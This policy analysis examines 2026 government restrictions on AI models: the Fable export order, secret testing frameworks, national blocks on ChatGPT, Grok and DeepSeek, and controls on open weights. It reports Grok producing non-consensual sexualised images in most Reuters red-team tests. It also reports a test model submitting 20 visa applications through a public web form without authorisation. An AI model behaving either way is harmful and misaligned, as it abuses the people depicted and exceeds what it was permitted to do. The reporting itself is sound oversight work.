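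Restoring the service was simple, but some effects of those weeks were permanent. Anyone who used Fable from 9 to 12 June kept its answers, including any flaws it had found. Customers also learned that they could lose access to an American model on a Friday evening, which gives them a reason to keep a second supplier or a model they can run themselves.

Whether the order prevented any attacks is unknown. Anthropic's account mentions no attacks that used the bypass, which would be expected both if the bypass was harmless and if the shutdown came in time to prevent them.

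### Is remote use an export?

The Commerce Department gave two legal grounds for the order. One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person regardless of country.

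Both grounds apply only if giving someone access to a model counts as exporting it. Exporting normally means sending goods, software or technical information abroad. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law also treats that as an export to the person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But a user of a hosted model sends a request and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the source code.

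The department's position in June contradicted its earlier advice. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, it said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that a 2016 rule excluded merely potential access to a technology from the meaning of "release". Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. The bill would be unnecessary if the department already had that power.

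The government's best argument is probably that hosted models can be distilled, meaning that someone can train a new model on their answers. Anthropic has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek copy its models' abilities this way. If enough answers amount to a copy, selling access resembles handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay counters with the example of ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that computers run, but the export rules do not treat giving that version to a foreign national as a deemed export. It is hard to see why the chance of laborious copying should count for a model when it does not count for other software.

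The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has raised another possibility, that individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This argument could justify restricting a particular piece of attack code, but the letter restricted the two models as a whole and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help someone make.

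The department would have had a stronger case over model weights. An essay on model outputs in Just Security notes that the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have extended export controls to weights. The Trump administration did not enforce the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, saying it stifled innovation. Even without that rule, giving a foreign employee the weights is probably a release of technology. The case for the June order was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own foreign engineers, but the department exempted them for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

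Treasury sanctions would not have been an easy substitute. The sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably qualify.

The argument that remote use is not an export looks stronger, but the only known court challenge ended without a ruling. Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June (The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026)). It asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under the statute. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export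 Controls in Law360*, a lawyer at the firm objects that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so challengers have to argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Such a case can easily last longer than the 18 days this order was in force, so the department could issue another short order before a court had resolved the legal question.

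### The unpublished August framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June executive order. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the administration did not release the document or say when testing would start. Officials instead went through the framework with selected companies, and three sources cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* said there were no plans to publish it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions*.

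Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed sources in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*:

| Subject | Reported content |
|---|---|
| Models covered | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, neither of which has a clear definition |
| Security during the review | Storage in high-security environments, limits on which employees can use the model, and detailed logs of who does |
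| Reviewers | Officials from across the administration instead of a single agency |
| Version to submit | As close as possible to the one the public will get |
| Open models | Excluded, with an explicit statement that the framework does not restrict them after release |

The security rules address a real problem, because each copy the government holds is another that a spy could steal. Testing a nearly finished version also makes the results more relevant to the released product. But if testers find a serious fault a few weeks before launch, the developer has little time to fix it and a strong commercial reason to argue that it doesn't matter.

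Excluding open models is difficult to justify on safety grounds, because no one can stop an open model after its release. The White House may have been thinking more about competition with China, whose developers publish many of the leading open models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who favours open models, met Trump and Lutnick the week before the company briefings, which Nvidia staff attended. Axios does not report that Huang influenced the decision.

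The test questions have to stay secret, partly so that developers cannot train a model to score just below the threshold, but the definitions, the deadlines and the process for choosing partners do not. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework, which officials showed mainly to large companies, leaving out most open-source developers. A start-up cannot prepare for a review whose rules it hasn't read. Foreign governments also cannot tell whether an American model on sale in their country passed the review, failed it or never went through it.

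### Britain loses and regains early access

NIST reports that America's CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute jointly evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems in 2025, and that both companies made security improvements as a result. Britain had no legal right to test the systems, and the companies gave it access voluntarily.

In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the UK AI Security Institute new models until US agencies had tested them. Politico reported the request on 24 September, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A senior US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first, that the developers were American companies, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier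 model.

By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 for American organisations only, without giving it to the British institute. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that this was the second time in a month that the company had not submitted a model there.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed course and that American developers could again share models with the institute before release. Neither the administration nor the two companies immediately confirmed this to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026).

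The American reasoning had some merit. A country will want to fix any flaws a new model can find in its power grid before sharing the model, and each extra tester adds to the risk of a leak. But the British institute has experience that US agencies lack, and a second team may notice something the first missed. If the Americans used their full 30 days and the developer launched straight afterwards, the British would have no time to test the model before the launch.

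Britain's experience weakens the case for relying on an ally's voluntary access. It lost access because of an informal request that cited no law, and apparently regained it the same way. A written agreement with the US could guarantee a minimum testing period and specify when either side may suspend it. The EU has more legal protection because the AI Act gives the Commission its own power to test models, but that power is of little use before a model reaches the European market.

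### Licensing without a licence

Within days of the June order, Transformer argued that developers now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. The Center for American Progress later made the same case in more detail. It argued that the framework is "voluntary" in name only and amounts to de facto licensing, because the government sets the standard, helps decide who gets a model early and, in practice, tells companies when they may release it to the public.

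The GPT-5.6 launch is the main evidence for this. OpenAI had no legal duty to limit the launch, but it had just seen the government shut down a rival's model, and it waited for approval. This sequence suggests pressure, though OpenAI may also have had its own reasons to agree, such as wanting to influence the framework while officials were writing it. It called the limited launch a "short-term step" and said it was the best route to wider access.

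Unlike a normal licensing system, the American arrangement has no published criteria, deadline for decisions or right of appeal, so in some ways it is harder on developers. But it is narrower, because most companies can release models without asking permission. In the two known cases from June, the public waited 19 days for Fable to return and 12 days for the government to clear GPT-5.6.

The lack of criteria also makes it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some observers suspected the government of targeting the company again in June. A more innocent explanation is that Anthropic had declined to delay its launch and researchers had reported a specific bypass. Without published reasons, outsiders cannot rule out either explanation. The Center for American Progress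 gives a hypothetical example of abuse in which an administration secretly approves its own party as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the opposition.

Foreign commentators worried more about the effect on other countries. RUSI sees the order as part of a shift in which governments decide who may use frontier AI on national security grounds instead of through open politics. A Brazilian hospital that lost access to Fable in June had no obvious authority to turn to, while an American company can at least take its complaint to a court in Washington.

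### New demands since October

The administration has since moved from making requests of AI companies to making demands, at least over security incidents. On 9 October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, declared that all AI companies must report security incidents involving their models and fix the cause. It called this a national security obligation but did not mention any penalty, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Anthropic had just told the State Department that a model in testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form. Officials had processed none of them.

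The legal basis for the demand is unclear. As with the June letter, a company might comply because it fears what the government could do next. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification". They did not say how many hours or days count as a delay.

The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. The task force asked the president's science advisers to report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government of hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The task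 force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting.

In November the task force discussed how to get operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks carried out with AI. These reports would be a useful check on what developers disclose. The existing law on sharing information about cyberattacks was due to expire in December, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that the task force does not include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. That agency is the government's usual contact for many of these operators, and the June executive order had given it a role in designing the framework.

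### Proposed repairs

Most critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous model quickly, but they want Congress to specify when and on what evidence. War on the Rocks argues that the United States needs both a credible body to evaluate models, so that officials don't act on claims nobody has checked, and a legal power to act on the findings, so that they don't misuse laws written for something else. The article proposes a narrow emergency power that requires written findings, strict time limits, a proportionate response and court review, with the burden of proof on the government.

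Under such a law, the Commerce Department could still have acted on 12 June, but it would have had to state what the bypass let people do and explain why it could not restrict only cybersecurity requests. With a seven-day limit, for example, officials would have needed an independent finding by 19 June to continue the suspension. Anthropic's comparison with other models would have been the obvious evidence to check.

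The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that Congress define each agency's role and make CAISI the lead evaluator. CAISI has tested commercial models for years and belongs to a standards agency that can publish its methods. The NSA knows more about real attacks but can disclose much less. It could sensibly contribute classified tests while CAISI remained responsible for the overall finding.

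The Center for American Progress also wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction and a way for Congress to override it. An override would be slow, so it would help more against a ban lasting months than against one like June's. Anthropic has called for strong regulation that treats all frontier developers equally, with a lasting and transparent process.

Mayer Brown suggests that the Commerce Department could, without Congress, publish a temporary entry on the export control list stating which technical abilities concern the government. Every developer would then know in advance whether its model might need a licence. But the entry would not settle whether remote use counts as an export.

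By August, Congress had several bills to consider. The Remote Access Security Act would settle the export question in the government's favour but would not by itself create an evaluator. The Center for American Progress describes two others, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of the remaining problems.

These proposals mainly protect American developers and their customers. Allied governments would gain more from advance notice of an order and a short transition period for essential services, such as hospitals, that depend on the model. The US government could offer both even in an emergency by cutting off the risky capability at once and giving those services a few days to replace the model's other functions.

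## National bans, regional limits and open-weight models

The June order ended everyone's access to Fable because Anthropic could not exclude only foreigners. More often, a government or company blocks access to a system in one place while it stays available elsewhere. Users there can then give up the tool, switch to another, or disguise their location.

### Italy blocks ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority announced a block on ChatGPT, citing privacy concerns. Italians lost access on 1 April and got it back on 28 April. Programmers in neighbouring countries could use ChatGPT throughout, so economists could use them as a comparison group.

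Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, followed about 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in Italy with the change in Austria and France over the same days, so that anything affecting all three countries cancels out. The main measure was the chance that a user published a new version of a program on a given day, which averaged 2.4%. After the block, this chance rose by 0.2 percentage points in the comparison countries and fell by 1.0 point in Italy. The estimated effect is therefore a fall of 1.2 points, half the average.

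The draft's abstract misleadingly describes this as a 50% fall in output. The fall appeared only in published versions among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and only on the first two working days. Three other measures of activity showed no significant change.

Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced the draft with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covers more than 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. They found no significant overall effect on the amount or quality of code, though Italians resolved fewer reported problems. Less experienced users did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of contributing code on a given day rose by about two percentage points from 23%, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One explanation is that novices had been losing time on answers they could not recognise as wrong.

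Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same block and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks and found that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%, with the largest drop among novices. They attribute the disagreement to the earlier paper's short window of four working days before and after the block, but this cannot fully explain it, because they estimate that productivity fell 8.7% in the first week alone. The two teams also used different comparison countries and different measures of output. The block probably had a modest effect on programmers, but whether it raised or lowered novices' output is unsettled.

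The evidence on evasion is more consistent. A virtual private network (VPN) hides a user's location by routing their traffic through another country. On the first working day of the block, Italian searches for VPNs were 52 points higher on Google's 0-to-100 index than Kreitmeir and Raschky predicted from other EU countries. The effect faded over the next three days, which is consistent with people having found what they needed. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals its users' locations, was about 9% higher over the week.

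None of these researchers could see who was still using ChatGPT. The search figures cover all Italian internet users, not just programmers, and a search for a VPN does not prove that anyone installed one. Programmers could also switch to tools that remained legal, such as GitHub Copilot, so the studies measure the loss of one product rather than of AI altogether. They also leave out any privacy gains for Italians, which were the purpose of the block. Programmers depend on AI far more today, so a similar block would probably disrupt their work more than the 2023 block did.

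By blocking ChatGPT, one regulator in a large market got OpenAI to change the product within a month. Before the service returned to Italy, OpenAI explained more fully how it used personal data, gave Europeans a form to object to training on their data, and added an age check for Italians.

### Three countries block Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also answers users of his social network X. Around the end of 2025, people used it to make large numbers of sexualised images of real women and some children. On 10 January 2026, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Malaysia followed the next day, and the Philippines on 16 January. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, saw the start of a pattern in which Southeast Asian states act early on AI safety.

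*Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes new limits that X announced on 14 January. Grok's account on X would no longer edit photos of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Only paying subscribers could create or edit images, which made abusers easier to identify. X also blocked users from generating pictures of real people in swimwear or underwear where the law forbids such images.

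| Country | Block began | Access returned | What the government obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 10 January | Conditionally, from 1 February | A letter setting out planned safeguards |
| Malaysia | 11 January | 23 January | X's confirmation that it had added safeguards |
| Philippines | 16 January | 21 January | A pledge to remove deepfake editing features for the local market |

Malaysia had said its block on Grok would stay until the companies could prove their safeguards worked. Engadget's *Malaysia lifts ban on Grok after taking X at its word* suggests that the regulator accepted less than proof. Philippine officials said they had checked the safeguards and were satisfied, according to ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026). Indonesia promised continuous checks and threatened to block Grok again if X broke its commitments, according to ANTARA's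 *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*.

Tests elsewhere suggest that all three should have asked for more. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* describes how nine Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain gave Grok clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualised versions, often saying that the person had not consented. In mid-January, just as the new limits arrived, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%). In late January it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), a drop that could be due to chance. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused every similar request. Grok's public account on X had improved, but the separate chatbot mostly had not.

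The reporters were outside the three blocking countries, and Grok may have behaved better inside them. The governments could have checked this by agreeing on a list of test requests and running it from all three capitals before restoring access. If the requests were chosen at random, 299 refusals in a row would have supported a claim that Grok blocked at least 99% of such requests.

It is hard to say how much the three countries achieved by acting together. X changed Grok four days after the first block, but Britain's media regulator had opened an investigation that week, and California opened one the day X announced the changes. The three countries have more than 400 million people between them, and because they shared a complaint, X could answer several governments with one set of changes. But each government negotiated its own terms and restored access on its own date. Italy, acting alone,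 had obtained comparable concessions from OpenAI.

IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the images were still online despite the January changes. The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, and two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies on 23 November, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). Those cases take longer than a block, but officials can use them to demand internal records.

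A national block also addresses only part of this harm. It makes such images harder to create in Jakarta, but someone in another country can still make one of an Indonesian woman and send it to her family.

### DeepSeek and limits by ownership

Most governments that restricted the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025 were worried about where users' data went. Italy's data protection authority blocked its app in January. South Korea stopped new downloads in February and allowed them again in April, after the company revised its privacy policy. Australia and Taiwan barred the service from government devices.

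DeepSeek had also published its models' weights. On 29 January 2025, Microsoft put DeepSeek's R1 model on its own cloud service, so customers could use it without sending any data to DeepSeek in China. This is a good outcome for a government worried about privacy. If the worry had been that R1 could help someone build a weapon, blocking the app would have done almost nothing to prevent that.

Companies also restrict who can use their models. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, but Chinese firms could use them through subsidiaries registered elsewhere. In September 2025 it began refusing any company that is more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places it does not serve. A start-up in Singapore with a Chinese parent loses access, whatever it wants the model for. Ownership is easier to check than the nationality of each user, because a company has to show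 its records only once. But an owner can stay under the threshold by holding 49%, or conceal its stake through several layers of companies.

Firms with a reputation or a contract to protect usually obey limits by country or ownership. Others can get around them with a VPN, a borrowed identity or an unofficial reseller like those that Zhang and colleagues tested. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages under 700 per account, which could pass for a busy customer's ordinary use. Providers can look for accounts that behave alike and close them, so the limits make large-scale copying more expensive, but they do much less to stop one person with a few harmful questions.

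### What regulators lose with open weights

In all these cases, regulators could deal with whoever was running the service. Italy could make demands of OpenAI, and Indonesia could get a letter from X. Such demands are much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights.

Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and users can remove its safeguards, so a promise like the one xAI made to the Philippines would affect only users who kept the safeguards in place. There are also no central usage logs, so investigators cannot tell even roughly how many people have used the model for fraud, or whether a rule has reduced that number.

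Governments can still prosecute people who use an open-weight model to commit crimes, fine companies that host it without safeguards, and order websites to take down versions made for abuse. These measures work reasonably well against a business that sells fake nude images, because it needs customers and a way to take payment. They work poorly against someone who runs the model in private, because that person is at least as hard to detect as the undeclared computers that treaty inspectors would struggle to find.

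### How long a restriction on a closed model protects

A restriction on a closed model loses most of its value when an equally capable open model appears. If a government restricts the closed model r months after its release, and the open model appears L months after that same release, the restriction can protect people for at most L − r months.

Estimates of L vary. The research group Epoch AI calculated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months on an index that combines many benchmarks. For hacking, the leading closed model in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to its first partners on 7 April. By 7 July a Chinese model, Z.AI's GLM 5.2, was almost as good at finding software flaws, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). That would also be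 a lag of about three months, though finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it. Anthropic had predicted in June that many companies would have models comparable to Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

The table applies these figures to the order of 12 June, on the assumption that Fable's hacking ability was roughly that of Mythos Preview.

| Lag | An equal open model arrives | Longest protection from a restriction on 12 June |
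|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7 July 2026 | 25 days |
| 6 months | 7 October 2026 | 117 days |
| 12 months | 7 April 2027 | 299 days |

If open-weight models lagged by three months, nearly three quarters of that time had passed before the government acted. The 19-day suspension of Fable would then have provided most of the protection still available. Keeping the model off the market into the autumn would have inconvenienced its customers but denied attackers little, since they could have downloaded a substitute.

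The value of a three-to-six-month lag depends on how much defenders can repair in that time. Nearly seven months after Mythos Preview's debut, open-source maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, while large companies with their own engineers did far better. So the lag is long enough to protect a browser and its users, but too short for most volunteer projects.

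Several things could make these estimates wrong. Some open-weight developers may train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in practice. Closed developers also test a model internally for weeks or months before releasing it, so their technical lead is longer than the gap between public release dates. An attacker who downloads a large model also needs expensive hardware, or a hosting provider that doesn't check what the model is used for. On the other hand, if a rival company already sells an equally capable closed model, restricting one developer provides no protection even at the start.

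The restriction may change the lag. If developers of open models learn partly by training on a closed model's answers, cutting off their access should slow them down. But the restriction also gives customers a reason to move to open models, and the extra revenue and attention could speed up those models' development.

### China's draft export controls

Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so China's rules on publishing weights affect people everywhere. In July 2026, Chinese officials met domestic AI companies to discuss restrictions that might cover both open and closed models, according to a Reuters report cited by RANE. Trivium China, a research firm, described Beijing as limiting the spread of China's open models abroad while Washington limited their entry into the United States.

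The draft followed on 16 October. It would add 40 technologies to China's catalogue of controlled exports, 14 of them to the prohibited section and 26 to the restricted section, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026). Twenty-three of the 40 concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters. Exporters of restricted technologies need a licence.

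The treatment of a model depends on how it reaches foreign users:

- **Remote access.** The controls would not cover use through websites, apps or programming interfaces, even if the model behind them contains restricted technology.
- **Deployment abroad.** The controls would apply if a company installs such a model on servers outside China or licenses it to a foreign firm.
- **Open-source releases.** Technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

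AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports the last two provisions. It also quotes the commerce ministry as saying that most AI technology would stay freely exportable. The ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

The ministry took comments until 15 November, but a registration requirement applied immediately, even to exports already under way, according to a consultant cited in China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026). Within a week, an account affiliated with state television announced that DeepSeek and the developer MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, as *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports. The system therefore doesn't ban open release, but the state learns of a release beforehand, and a licence requirement would let it refuse.

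This is nearly the reverse of American practice. In June the US government treated remote use of a hosted model as an export, although the provider could log every request and shut the service down. The US government's voluntary testing framework leaves out open models. China would restrict transfers of the model itself, which nobody can reverse, but not remote use. Controlling transfers rather than remote use makes more sense on safety grounds. It also suits China's commercial interests, because its companies can continue selling access while the state keeps the technology from rivals.

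A foreign government cannot rely on the controls to protect it. Officials in Beijing would decide which models are too dangerous to publish, and they might block a model for its commercial value or approve one that mainly endangers other countries. The controls unavoidably exempt published technology, so they do not affect the capable models already on people's computers.

### Should governments restrict open release?

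Supporters of restriction argue that allowing a dangerous model is a worse mistake than delaying a harmless one, because users can wait two months for a harmless model but nobody can undo the release of a dangerous one. Z.AI held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, which shows that a short delay need not ruin a developer of open-weight models. Opponents reply that a regulator blamed for every disaster and never for a delay will keep asking for more time. That is a good reason to set a legal deadline for the check, but not to abandon it.

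The lag provides a second argument, because a government that tests and restricts only closed models gains a few months at most and penalises the developers who kept the ability to fix their mistakes. The obvious objection is that the leading open developers are in China, so an American restriction on American open models would barely change what an attacker can download. This objection is convincing if only one country adopts the rule, but much weaker if both do, and China's draft would give Beijing the legal means to take part in such a rule.

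The case for protecting open release rests largely on independence. The Brazilian hospital that lost Fable in June could have kept working if it had run an open model on its own computers, because no foreign government could have switched that model off. Researchers can examine open models without a company's permission, and volunteers who maintain small programs can use them to look for flaws in their code without passing a vetting process. Pressure from abroad also tends to strengthen demand for alternatives. According to DigiChina's *Beyond DeepSeek*, the United States cut Chinese developers off from the most powerful training chips in October 2022. Those developers later built the open models that much of the world now uses, though nobody knows how far they would have got with the chips.

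Most of these benefits don't depend on having the most dangerous model. The hospital needs help with patient notes and appointments, and last year's open model can do much of that. A developer can also leave some hazardous material out of the training data. This is more promising for biology than for hacking, because a model that is good at repairing software will usually be good at breaking it.

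Defenders of openness also ask how much a new model adds to the tools criminals already have. Any one release may add very little, in which case banning it would be pointless. But each release raises the baseline for judging the next, so ten releases can together add a great deal even if none of them looks alarming on its own.

A narrow rule would answer most of these objections. Governments could require developers to test frontier models for a few severe dangers before publishing the weights, and exempt all other models. If a model failed, its developer would have to wait for a fixed period before publishing, so that software makers and health agencies could prepare. Meanwhile, the developer could offer hosted access with safeguards. The waiting period should end once anyone can download an equally capable model elsewhere, because the delay would no longer protect anyone. Such a rule would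 do little unless both the United States and China applied it. Each would also need some way to check that the other was not giving its own developers an easier test.
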